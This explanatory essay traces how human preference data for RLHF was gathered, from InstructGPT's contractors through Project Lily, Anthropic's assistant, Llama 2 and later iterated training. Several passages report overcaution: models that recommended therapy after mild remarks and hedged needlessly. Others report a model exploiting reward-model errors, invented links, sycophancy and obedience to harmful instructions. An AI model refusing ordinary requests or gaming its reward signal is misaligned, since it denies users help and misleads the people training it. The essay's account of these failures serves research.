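GPT-3 could continue almost any text, which is a different skill from doing what someone asks. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. A page of writing exercises might well continue with more assignments, but nobody who typed the request would want them.

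Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's Playground, a web page where customers could try out its models. Whenever a customer switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI displayed an alert that it might use their prompts for training. People rarely typed plain instructions into the original GPT-3, so the contractors had to write prompts for training the first InstructGPT model.

Because of this history, contractors had to interpret strangers' requests mostly when they ranked responses. In the first stage, they wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, and contractors had also written 89% of the prompts. In the second stage, they ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, 80% of which customers had written.

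The contractors also sorted the ranking prompts by use. The examples below are shortened from ones that the researchers made up to resemble real requests:

| Use | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story in which a bear befriends a seal |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books to read next |
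| Chat | 8.4% | Play a chatbot that answers sarcastically |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a second-grade student |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is, from 1 to 10 |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Answer a question about a story in the prompt |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List every place name in an article |
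| Other | 3.5% | "start with where" |

In closed question answering, the prompt contains the text the answer should come from, so an annotator can check the response against it. Only 2.6% of prompts were of this kind. Generation and brainstorming prompts, which many different responses could satisfy, made up about 57%.

Researchers at the time often trained and tested models on public collections of language tasks, which favor tasks that a program can score. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two such collections, FLAN and T0, and had annotators compare the resulting models with InstructGPT on customers' prompts. The annotators preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The researchers attributed this to the collections' lack of variety and their focus on question answering and classification, which made up only about 18% of what customers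 wanted.

### Working out what someone meant

Annotators had to infer from the prompt what a good response would be. In one example, the model has to play Marv, a chatbot that answers reluctantly and sarcastically. When a customer asks how many pounds are in a kilogram, Marv complains about having to answer this again. A polite answer to the next question would be a failure, although politeness would count in a response's favor for almost any other prompt.

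Other prompts contained no instruction. One lists questions with short answers, giving a normal answer for Batman and a question mark for the invented word "torsalplexity", and ends with an unanswered question about the capital of California. The annotator has to infer that the customer wants a similarly short answer, "Sacramento", and would presumably want a question mark if the last question contained a nonsense word.

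In a few examples, the user's intent can't be inferred from the prompt. One is just the sentence "I like to play Call of Duty" written four times. Annotators were told to skip such prompts. They marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts, and marked the same share of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous.

Those figures include only the prompts that looked unclear to the annotators. A prompt such as "explain inflation" looks clear, even though it can be read in many ways. Skipping unclear prompts saves annotators from guessing, but it also removes cases that could have taught the model when to ask what somebody means.

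### Forty contractors and one chat room

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. It screened candidates first because customers' prompts covered a far wider range than Reddit summaries and sometimes involved sensitive subjects. Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political material. They also ranked several responses to customers' prompts and wrote their own responses to sensitive ones. The researchers compared the candidates' flags and rankings with their own.

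Candidates had a better chance of getting the job if they ranked responses as the researchers did. The researchers kept the group small so that they could stay in close contact with contractors who worked full-time. They answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, as they had in the 2020 summary project. Contractors generally skipped prompts that required expertise they lacked, though some used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak.

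The researchers also hired a second group from the same two companies, without a screening test, and used none of its judgments for training. These contractors agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), compared with 72.6% (±1.5 points) for the screened group.

Surprisingly, the unscreened group agreed more, at about 0.55 after the correction for chance, compared with 0.45 for the screened group. One possible reason is that the unscreened group only evaluated finished models, whose responses may have differed more obviously in quality than several attempts by one model. If so, the two rates reflect the difficulty of the comparisons as much as the people making them. Either way, the screening can't have been necessary for agreement at this level.

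### Training on a whole ranking at once

For each prompt, a contractor put four to nine responses in order. The 33,000 rankings therefore contain somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, depending on how many responses each one included. Training the reward model means reducing a number called the loss, which for a single ranking is:

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum over all pairs of log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

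Here r is the reward model's score for a response, and σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability by the Bradley–Terry formula. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the loss, because the logarithm of a probability near 1 is close to zero, but a confident wrong prediction adds a lot.

For the four explanations of inflation, ranked from A to D, the reward model predicts a 69% probability that A is preferred to B, which gives that pair a loss of 0.37. It predicts a 94% probability that A is preferred to D, which gives a loss of only 0.07. The average loss over all six pairs is 0.25. A reward model that gave all four explanations the same score would have a loss of 0.69, because it would predict a 50% probability for every pair.

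If the annotator had ranked B above A and left the rest alone, the term for that pair would have risen from 0.37 to 1.17, and the loss for the ranking to 0.39. Training would then have moved the scores of A and B closer together. If the annotator had put D above A, the term for that pair would have been 2.77, and training would have pushed their scores together much harder.

Dividing by the number of pairs gives all rankings the same weight, which makes sense given that one person produced each ranking in one sitting. Without the division, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

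The researchers found that the way they fed the pairs to the reward model also mattered. At first they shuffled all the comparisons together, as though each had come from a separate judgment. Each response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so the reward model adjusted to the same response up to eight separate times. After a single pass through the data it had overfitted, meaning that it had learned the peculiarities of its training examples and did worse on new ones. It could, for instance, learn that one explanation of inflation tends to win without learning much about why.

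The solution was to treat all the pairs from a prompt as a single training example. The reward model scores each of the nine responses once, and a single update to the model then takes all 36 pairs of scores into account. This stopped the overfitting and made the reward model much more accurate at predicting choices outside its training data. The method also needs much less computing, since training pair by pair would mean processing responses at least 36 times.

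Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even when training the 175-billion-parameter language model, because a reward model of that size took more compute to run and its training could be unstable.

### Predicting people who had not taken part

A reward model could learn just the habits of the 40 contractors. To check, the researchers divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% (±0.4 points) of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% (±0.9 points) of those made by contractors in the excluded group.

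Those percentages are close to the 72.6% agreement among the contractors themselves, so the reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as a colleague's own choice would have. Its accuracy fell by roughly three points on contractors whose rankings it had not been trained on, which suggests that it had learned mostly shared standards and only a few personal ones. However, everyone in the test had passed the same screening and could ask the same researchers for advice. The test therefore shows that the scores carry over from some of these contractors to others, but it is not good evidence that they carry over to the public.

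Members of the unscreened group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) concluded that the models had not just been fitted to the preferences of the people who trained them, but added that nobody yet knew how they would perform for broader groups, or on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

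Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to plain GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons (±3 points). They even preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the GPT-3 model with 175 billion. All the test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not used in training.

Some of this advantage came from giving GPT-3 requests with nothing before them. People who know GPT-3 put a few examples or an introduction before the request, which makes a helpful answer the natural continuation. Two of the researchers therefore spent an hour each competing to find the best introduction, as scored by the reward model. InstructGPT won 71% of the time (±4 points) against GPT-3 with the winning introduction. Results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

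The rankings evidently missed some loss of ability. After reinforcement learning, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers recovered most of the lost performance by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the later training. This made little difference to annotators' preferences, presumably because customers' prompts seldom called for these abilities.

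### When a helpful response is a bad one

The researchers wanted responses to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but these aims can conflict. If a customer asks for a convincing fake review of a restaurant, the most helpful response is to write one. An annotator ranking that review against a refusal needs to know which aim comes first.

OpenAI asked its annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when ranking answers for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers explained that putting harmlessness first in training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse, which they left for later work.

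An annotator following the instructions could therefore compare the same two responses and prefer the fake review during training but the refusal during evaluation, because the order of priorities had changed. The reward model had learned only the order used in training. The InstructGPT paper calls the models' tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps their greatest limitation.

The rankings made InstructGPT better at doing what people asked, even when they asked for something harmful. In tests of toxic language, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful response. Without that request, the difference disappeared. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

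Early in the project, the researchers also tried to measure harm directly by having annotators mark whether each response was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the text would be used. A page of insults is harmful if a customer service chatbot sends it to someone, but it may be useful to a programmer who needs examples to train a filter against insults. The annotator sees the same words in both cases and can't tell who wrote the prompt.

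Annotators instead answered several narrower yes-or-no questions, including whether the response was inappropriate for a customer assistant, contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group, or gave harmful advice. Most of these are easier to answer from the text alone, so the answers are probably more consistent, but together they don't measure harm. A polite, well-written phishing email could pass nearly all of these checks. Most of these problems were also too rare in customers' prompts to reveal any statistically significant difference between the models.

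The researchers also limited judgments of truthfulness mostly to what annotators could check. Annotators recorded invented facts mainly on tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt. On those tasks, 21% of InstructGPT's responses contained invented information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. The researchers used a separate test for statements about the wider world.

Even a sensible instruction could have unwanted effects. The researchers had asked annotators to reward responses that admitted uncertainty. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's size, weight and density before mentioning that the cannonball might obliterate the pumpkin. The researchers suspected that annotators had rewarded hedging and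 that the reward model had learned to do the same. They did not test this, but it fits how a reward model learns. An annotator may reward a caveat because the question is uncertain, but the ranking doesn't record that reason.

### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their model had learned the preferences of particular contractors, and were careful not to call these human values. The contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia, paid to work under instructions. The researchers' own preferences also influenced the model through those instructions and through their answers in the chat room.

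Customers also influenced the model, because it learned to do what they asked for. The researchers pointed out that a customer's wishes may differ from those of the people who use the customer's product. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its site for as long as possible, which those people may not want. The customers also didn't represent everyone who might use a language model. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted people from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

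The training data recorded few of the contractors' disagreements because, to save money, the researchers usually had only one person rank the responses to a given prompt. They could estimate how often contractors disagreed overall, but for most prompts they couldn't tell whether another contractor would have ranked the responses differently.

The InstructGPT paper also doubts that the average contractor is the right target. It suggests that when a text particularly affects a minority group, the preferences of annotators from that group should perhaps count for more. It considers training models that can adapt to different groups' preferences, but holds that no model can satisfy everyone at once. Someone would first have to choose the groups and decide how much weight to give each, and collecting more comparisons can't settle those choices.

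### Project Lily

Four years later, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the technology news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge possible responses. Cox had seen instruction guides, chat channels, real prompts and the rating system, and had spoken to someone who worked with the prompts.

A reviewer reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation, and summarizes what the user seems to be asking for. The reviewer then rates and critiques a set of responses that ChatGPT generated.

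The second step resembles the 2020 summary project, in which annotators wrote down what a summary meant before they read the original post. Writing the interpretation first probably makes reviewers less likely to favor a fluent response that answers a slightly different question. It also leaves a record, so if two reviewers give opposite ratings, a supervisor can see whether they disagreed about the quality of the responses or about what the user wanted, which can't be determined from a ranking alone. The written interpretation is still only the reviewer's guess, since nobody asks the user.

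According to one guide, an excellent response should "understand the user's intent, provide helpful and accurate assistance", and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Almost anyone would agree with this, partly because it leaves the hard decisions to the reviewer, such as how warm to be with a user who has just lost a parent or one who wants to convert a spreadsheet. The documents also show reviewers training ChatGPT not to present itself as human and to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flattering and agreeing with users. OpenAI had withdrawn a ChatGPT update over sycophancy in 2025.

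The dashboard doesn't show usernames, but it sometimes shows a "user memories summary" above the prompt. This describes what the person has used ChatGPT for before and may include roughly where they live and other personal details. OpenAI told 404 Media that it first runs conversations through its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. The company acknowledges in its description of the filter that it can remove too little or too much. Reviewers have instructions to report any personal information or safety concerns they find.

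### What the annotators knew about the user

The two projects gave annotators different evidence for their guess:

| | InstructGPT, 2022 | Project Lily, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the requests | Mostly customers trying out models in the Playground, plus contractors | ChatGPT users |
| What the annotator read | The prompt, typically a short one | The prompt, sometimes with a whole conversation |
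| Information about the person | Only what the prompt contained | Sometimes a summary of past use, location and other details |
| Record of the presumed intent | The contractor's choice of ranking | A written summary, made before rating |
| Form of the judgment | A ranking of four to nine responses, with ratings and yes-or-no questions for evaluation | Ratings and written critiques of several responses |
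| Removal of personal information | Annotators removed it before training | A model removes it before review |

Half of the prompts behind InstructGPT's rankings were no longer than 64 tokens, or about 50 words. Contractors could not see where a response would appear or who would read it. A reviewer on Project Lily may know that someone asking about inflation has spent the past month preparing for an economics exam, and can then reward a response that gives the definition the examiner expects. An InstructGPT contractor could have preferred the same response only by luck or by assuming that most people who ask about inflation are students.

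In Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, however, added context changed people's preferences mainly when the models could adapt their responses to it. If reviewers see a memory summary that ChatGPT didn't use to write the responses, they may find that none suits the user and have to choose the least bad one.

Personal context can also mislead reviewers. A user who has asked about exams for a month may be asking about inflation because their rent has gone up. Reviewers still have to decide whether the summary of a user's past activity is relevant to the current request.

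Protecting users' privacy can also make it harder to judge which answer suits them. A reviewer might need to know that a person has high blood pressure to choose the better answer about coffee, but many people would want a privacy filter to remove that information. A spokesperson for Meta, which faces the same choice, told Fortune (2025) that the company limits the personal information its contractors see, but lets them see some of it when they work on personalization.

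Users may know less about the reviewers than they did in 2022, when the Playground showed an alert whenever a customer selected an InstructGPT model. Some of the ChatGPT prompts that Cox saw asked the chatbot to keep the conversation private, so their writers apparently expected no human reader. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer until after the report had appeared, when it pointed to a help page, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed that it also uses human review, but only for users who have switched on the setting, and said it removes account identifiers first.

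### Annotators who leave the judging to a chatbot

All these arrangements depend on a person reading the responses and thinking about them. A week after the first report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) described contractors who had let AI do the work. Cox spoke to three people working on various OpenAI projects, and two said companies had removed contractors for this. One said it happened "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

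Contractors who check other people's work may not use AI for any part of the job, including grammar correction and translation. They also may not use AI detectors, because OpenAI's project documents describe them as unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, too many em dashes and suspiciously fast work. They must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their use of AI.

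Mercor, which employed two of the three contractors, replied that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule. OpenAI declined to comment, according to the report excerpt in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, instead described either choosing at random without paying attention or deliberately picking the worst response to sabotage the training. The contractor also wondered whether this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating the same kind of material.

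Simple arithmetic suggests that the doubt was reasonable. If 94% of careful annotators prefer explanation A to explanation D, and 20% of all annotators choose at random, A will still win 85% of the time. If that 20% deliberately pick the response they consider worse, A will win 76% of the time. The reward model would underestimate the gap but still rank the explanations in the right order. The 2020 summary project also found some useful information in doubtful choices. Random or deliberately wrong choices do more damage when only one person judges a prompt, though a reward model can partly correct for them by learning from similar prompts.

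Careless annotators are also fairly easy to notice, because they lower the agreement rate. If careful annotators agree 73% of the time and 20% of all annotators choose at random, the overall rate falls to about 65%. Giving everyone some of the same questions, with known answers, would identify the careless annotators.

Contractors who use the same chatbot are harder to find this way. Suppose 20% of contractors copy a chatbot's choices, which are always the same for a given pair of responses and match those of careful annotators 70% of the time. The copiers agree with careful annotators slightly less often than careful annotators agree with each other, but they always agree among themselves. The overall agreement rate therefore stays at 73%, and nobody could detect the copying from that number.

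Unlike random choices, a chatbot's choices may consistently favor one kind of response, so their errors would not cancel out. For example, language models that judge summaries tend to rate their own higher. A reward model trained on such choices would learn that bias as though it were a human preference. Model collapse is a separate problem, in which models can deteriorate when developers train them on text that other models wrote. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) noted that the contractors' accounts do not prove such a collapse in OpenAI's systems.

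It is hard to say how common any of this is, because the evidence comes from a few anonymous contractors and some internal documents, and none of it gives the share of judgments affected. According to one document, some projects had more than 10,000 contractors. No research team can get to know thousands of people in a chat room, as the InstructGPT researchers could with 40.

The conditions of the work may make shortcuts more tempting. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a Mercor worker under the pseudonym Katya. On Katya's first project, managers referred to the company buying the data only as "the client", and Mercor canceled the project within days of its start. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes after signing. Katya accepted and worked until too tired to stay awake.

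The new task was to grade a chatbot's conversations with real users, including how well it followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English. A learner may want the chatbot to correct every mistake or may just want to keep talking, and a reviewer in another country has to decide which the user wanted.

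## Repeated rounds of ranking and retraining: Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2

Most of the rankings behind InstructGPT compared responses from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on such rankings works well at first, but becomes less reliable as training changes the language model's responses. Suppose most early explanations of inflation are two vague sentences, and annotators prefer the longer ones because only those mention wages and rent. The reward model learns to score longer explanations higher. After training, every explanation covers wages and rent, and the longest also digress into German hyperinflation in 1923. Annotators would now prefer a shorter one, but the reward model was never trained on comparisons between complete explanations, so it still gives longer ones higher scores.

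Developers can ask annotators to rank the new responses too. But two good explanations are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, so annotators choose less reliably. Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 repeated the cycle for weeks and published figures on both problems. Their models are long out of date, but developers still publish very little about this part of their work.

### A choice at every turn

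*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant with 52 billion parameters. Anthropic's crowdworkers, people who take small paid tasks online, wrote their own prompts, whereas the InstructGPT contractors had mostly judged responses to prompts written by other people. The crowdworkers asked the model for advice or help with writing, and at each turn it gave two responses. The worker picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that response. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

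Under this arrangement, nobody has to guess what someone else meant. But a person who asks about inflation because their job requires them to ask something may not need the answer, so they may not notice that it would be useless to someone who did.

The researchers let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. They selected workers by reading samples of their conversations, not by how well the workers' choices matched the researchers' own, because they expected people who wrote well and kept the discussion interesting to judge well too. Early on, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data.

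When the researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.26, about half the figure for annotators and researchers in the 2020 summary project. The reward model trained on the workers' choices still picked the intended response 86% of the time on a separate set of comparisons that tested for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while people in another group's study averaged 75%.

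Workers could also do a second task, in which they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the *more* harmful of its two responses. The researchers kept this data separate because helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, as they did in the InstructGPT project. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, although large ones could learn both when trained on a mixture.

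### Better models, harder choices

Anthropic collected its data in three stages, with better responses at each one. In the second stage, the model typically wrote 16 responses and an early reward model picked the one to show. The last column gives the accuracy of the final reward model, meaning how often it predicted the worker's choice on helpfulness comparisons and others held back from that stage's data:

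| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harm comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best of several, chosen by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Models updated about once a week | 22,000 | None | 67% |

The third stage lasted about five weeks. Roughly once a week, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and language models from scratch, and gave the new language models to the workers. They often ran several versions at once to measure progress. Running several also kept the responses varied, because reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of what a model writes.

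Anthropic's researchers had good reason to expect an old reward model to fail. In one experiment, they split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against the first reward model and scored its responses with the second. The two reward models gave similar scores until the language model had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first gave higher scores than the second, so the language model was probably exploiting the first one's errors. This test needs no new human judgments, but it can miss errors that both reward models share.

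The drop in accuracy from 74% to 67% doesn't mean the reward model got worse. If people choose one response over another 60% of the time, even a perfect reward model can predict only 60% of their choices. Bai and colleagues also point out that the reward model had few very good responses to learn from.

To test whether the newer data helped, the researchers trained two models with the same settings. One learned from the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first stage. The other learned from about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages, so the totals were nearly equal. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on data from all three stages.

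This is better evidence than the 2019 summary project's test of fresh choices, since the quantity of data can't explain the result. But the experiment compared only two training runs. The researchers thought the workers had probably improved during the project, so the later comparisons may have been more careful as well as more recent. A third of the mixture also came from the second stage, which involved no reinforcement learning, so some of the benefit may have come from showing people better responses, regardless of how the researchers had produced them.

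Even with weekly updates, the reward model predicted larger improvements than the workers reported. Much of the gap arose because, in training, the language model wrote only the final response in a conversation that other models had already shaped, while the workers talked to it from the beginning. The reward model gave the workers' conversations lower scores.

### Fourteen weeks of comparisons

Meta worked on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the models of that name, describes 1,418,091 comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356. About 80% of the total came in the last seven weeks, when Meta had more annotators and they had become faster.

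The researchers had first paid people to write example answers. They stopped at 27,540, after checking 180 examples and finding that the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators'. They then put more of their effort into comparisons.

Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or they were unsure). As at Anthropic, helpfulness and safety had separate guidelines and separate data. Meta went further and trained a separate reward model for each. Their accuracy on new comparisons depended heavily on how clear the annotator had found the choice:

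| Annotator's verdict on the chosen response | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The reward models did little better than chance on the pairs of responses closest in quality. Annotators also agreed less with each other on these pairs, so there was probably little consistent preference for the models to predict.

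Over the 14 weeks, the share of close verdicts rose steeply and the share of "significantly better" verdicts fell. This alone lowers a reward model's overall accuracy. For example, if the four verdicts, from clearest to closest, made up 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of helpfulness comparisons in an early batch, a reward model with the accuracies in the table would predict about 68% of the choices. If the shares then changed to 10%, 25%, 30% and 35%, it would predict about 62%, even though its accuracy for each verdict stayed the same.

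Meta's researchers attributed the change to better models, which left annotators choosing between two good responses. But they had also asked annotators to move from simple prompts to harder ones, and the conversations grew longer, so better models may not fully explain the change.

The verdicts also went into training. The Bradley–Terry loss treats a narrow win and an overwhelming one alike, so the researchers subtracted a margin, m, from the difference in scores:

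loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser − m)

In one version, the margin m was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the closest pairs. If an annotator prefers one of two explanations of inflation and the reward model scores it 0.8 higher than the other, the loss without a margin is 0.37. With the margin, the loss is 0.49 if the annotator called the preferred explanation slightly better and 0.80 if they called it significantly better, so training pushes the scores further apart.

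This version raised accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0% on helpfulness overall and from 79.1% to 80.4% on the clearest pairs. Tripling the margins raised accuracy on the clearest pairs by another 0.3 points but lowered it by 0.7 points on the closest pairs. The researchers argued that the clearest pairs matter most for improving the model. That is plausible early on, when the model still gives bad responses, but annotators were seeing far fewer clear pairs by the last batches.

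### From one version to the next

Meta used the 14 batches in training five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. In each round, two variants of the model answered an annotator's prompt, with different amounts of randomness in their wording, and the annotator compared the two responses. In the last weekly batch, conversations averaged 4.3 turns and responses averaged 259 tokens. The researchers set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing.

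They then trained the reward models on the accumulated data, mixed with public datasets that included Anthropic's. They made only one pass through the data because more led to overfitting.

The researchers next used rejection sampling. The latest 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt, the best available reward model scored them, and the researchers trained the next version to imitate the highest-scoring ones. They also trained the smaller models in the family on these answers.

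V3 learned only from answers that V2 had written, and it was unexpectedly worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. If V2 rarely wrote good rhymes, V3 had few to imitate. From then on, the researchers included the best answers from all earlier versions. They reported that this solved the problem but gave no figures.

After V4 of Llama 2-Chat, Meta followed rejection sampling with the kind of reinforcement learning used for InstructGPT. This took 200 to 400 updates, each based on 512 responses. At about 330 seconds per update, the largest model needed about 18 to 37 hours, during which the reward models scored roughly 100,000 to 200,000 responses that nobody had to read. Each response's reward was based on its safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or that score was below 0.15, and on its helpfulness score otherwise.

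The researchers first used scores from their latest reward models to choose among candidates for the next version, which was quick but somewhat circular. As a check, they also scored responses with another reward model they had trained on a variety of public data, and its scores did not diverge from the others. People evaluated only the major versions. Both the old and new versions then supplied responses for the next batch of comparisons, so the annotators' choices also showed whether the new version was better.

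The final version of Llama 2 did better against OpenAI's ChatGPT of the time when models were the judges than when people were. Meta's own reward models rated it well ahead, and it won more than 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Human evaluators, who worked with a different and larger set of prompts, found the two about equally good. They preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called the other 31.5% ties.

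### How often developers repeat the cycle now

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as an ongoing process rather than a one-time algorithm. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of such a process. It covers Meta's social chatbots, the invented characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and reports 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. The reward came mainly from trained annotators' choices between responses, supplemented by predictions of what users would do, such as continuing the conversation. The annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were rather than how helpful.

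Before the public launch, people preferred each new version to the one before it only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model predicted 53.6% to 57.6%. Such small gains can add up. The chatbot's win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that much progress in four steps requires each version to beat the last about 52.3% of the time, which is within the range of people's preferences before the launch. But distinguishing 52.3% from an even split with the usual 95% confidence takes roughly 1,800 comparisons, so a team could easily mistake a step backward for progress.

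The twelfth version was over-optimized despite the eleven rounds before it. The reward model scored it higher than its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts sampled from users' conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. When some users received the new version, a measure of user engagement fell by 2.9%. The previous version had raised the same measure by 18.2%. Nie and colleagues now treat a reward model win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%.

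A month between versions may be longer than necessary. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compared three schedules. In the first, all the comparisons came from the starting model. In the second, the researchers retrained everything after every 25,600 comparisons, and in the third they adjusted both models after every 64. More frequent updates worked better. Their best method, which also updated after every 64, needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what the first schedule achieved with 200,000.

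Freshness explains only part of that tenfold saving, because the best method also selected which responses to compare. It generated 16 responses to each prompt and picked the pair on which 100 small reward predictors disagreed most. More importantly, a large reward model trained on real human choices made the comparisons in place of people. The same model judged the results, so any bias it had would have counted as quality. Researchers who study many rounds often use a stand-in like this, as in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Its judgments don't shift with fatigue or after a month of better responses, as a person's might.

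Other developers collect no new human comparisons. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) keeps generating new responses and scores them with a fixed, openly available reward model. It takes its prompts from the data that Anthropic released in 2022 but ignores the crowdworkers' choices.

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, quotes Meta's statement that "most of our training data is model-generated" for Llama 3. For Llama 4, it found only a vague remark about using language models to select good prompts and responses. Meta did use people for at least some of Llama 3's comparisons. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators judging responses about images saw output from a pool of recent models, which Meta updated every week.

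### Errors that come back every round

A new round corrects an outdated reward model. In the inflation example, annotators start choosing the shorter of two complete explanations, and the retrained reward model stops favoring length. More comparisons also average out careless or inconsistent choices, which are common. In one set of ratings examined in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated, though some of those prompts may have deserved different scores.

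When annotators consistently err in the same direction, their errors do not average out. Anthropic's researchers told the crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, even though they could have checked the addresses by clicking on them.

If annotators prefer an explanation of inflation with an invented link to the same explanation without it 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the version with the link a score 0.405 higher. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would only make the estimate of that difference more precise.

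Training can then magnify it. With the KL penalty from the 2020 summary project (β = 0.05), training carried to its optimum would multiply the odds of including the link by exp(0.405/0.05), or about 3,300. A model that began by inventing a link in one response out of 1,000 would end up inventing one in about three out of four. In the next round, most pairs would have an invented link in both responses, so annotators would have few chances to reject the links even if they had started checking them.

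Asking workers the wrong question causes the same kind of trouble. Anthropic asked them to pick the more harmful response, so the data showed what the model should avoid but hardly ever what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like. At one stage, many models answered any sensitive remark by recommending therapy or professional help, even when the user had expressed only mild displeasure. More of the same comparisons would not have helped much, since a flat refusal already scored well. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and they planned to have workers pick the best response to a harmful request.

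Another idea is to use a reward model to find the annotators' errors. *RLTHF* (2025) warns that wrong human choices are likely to carry over into later rounds. For the paper's experiments, the researchers trained a reward model on all of Anthropic's released comparisons and reversed the 25% of choices that it disagreed with. In *SEAL* (2025), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues found that a different reward model, trained partly on the same data, disagreed with 26% of the choices. GPT-4 Turbo made the same choice as the human in 34% of the cases where that reward model had disagreed with the human both before and after training on the data, and in 86% of the cases where the reward model had agreed both times.

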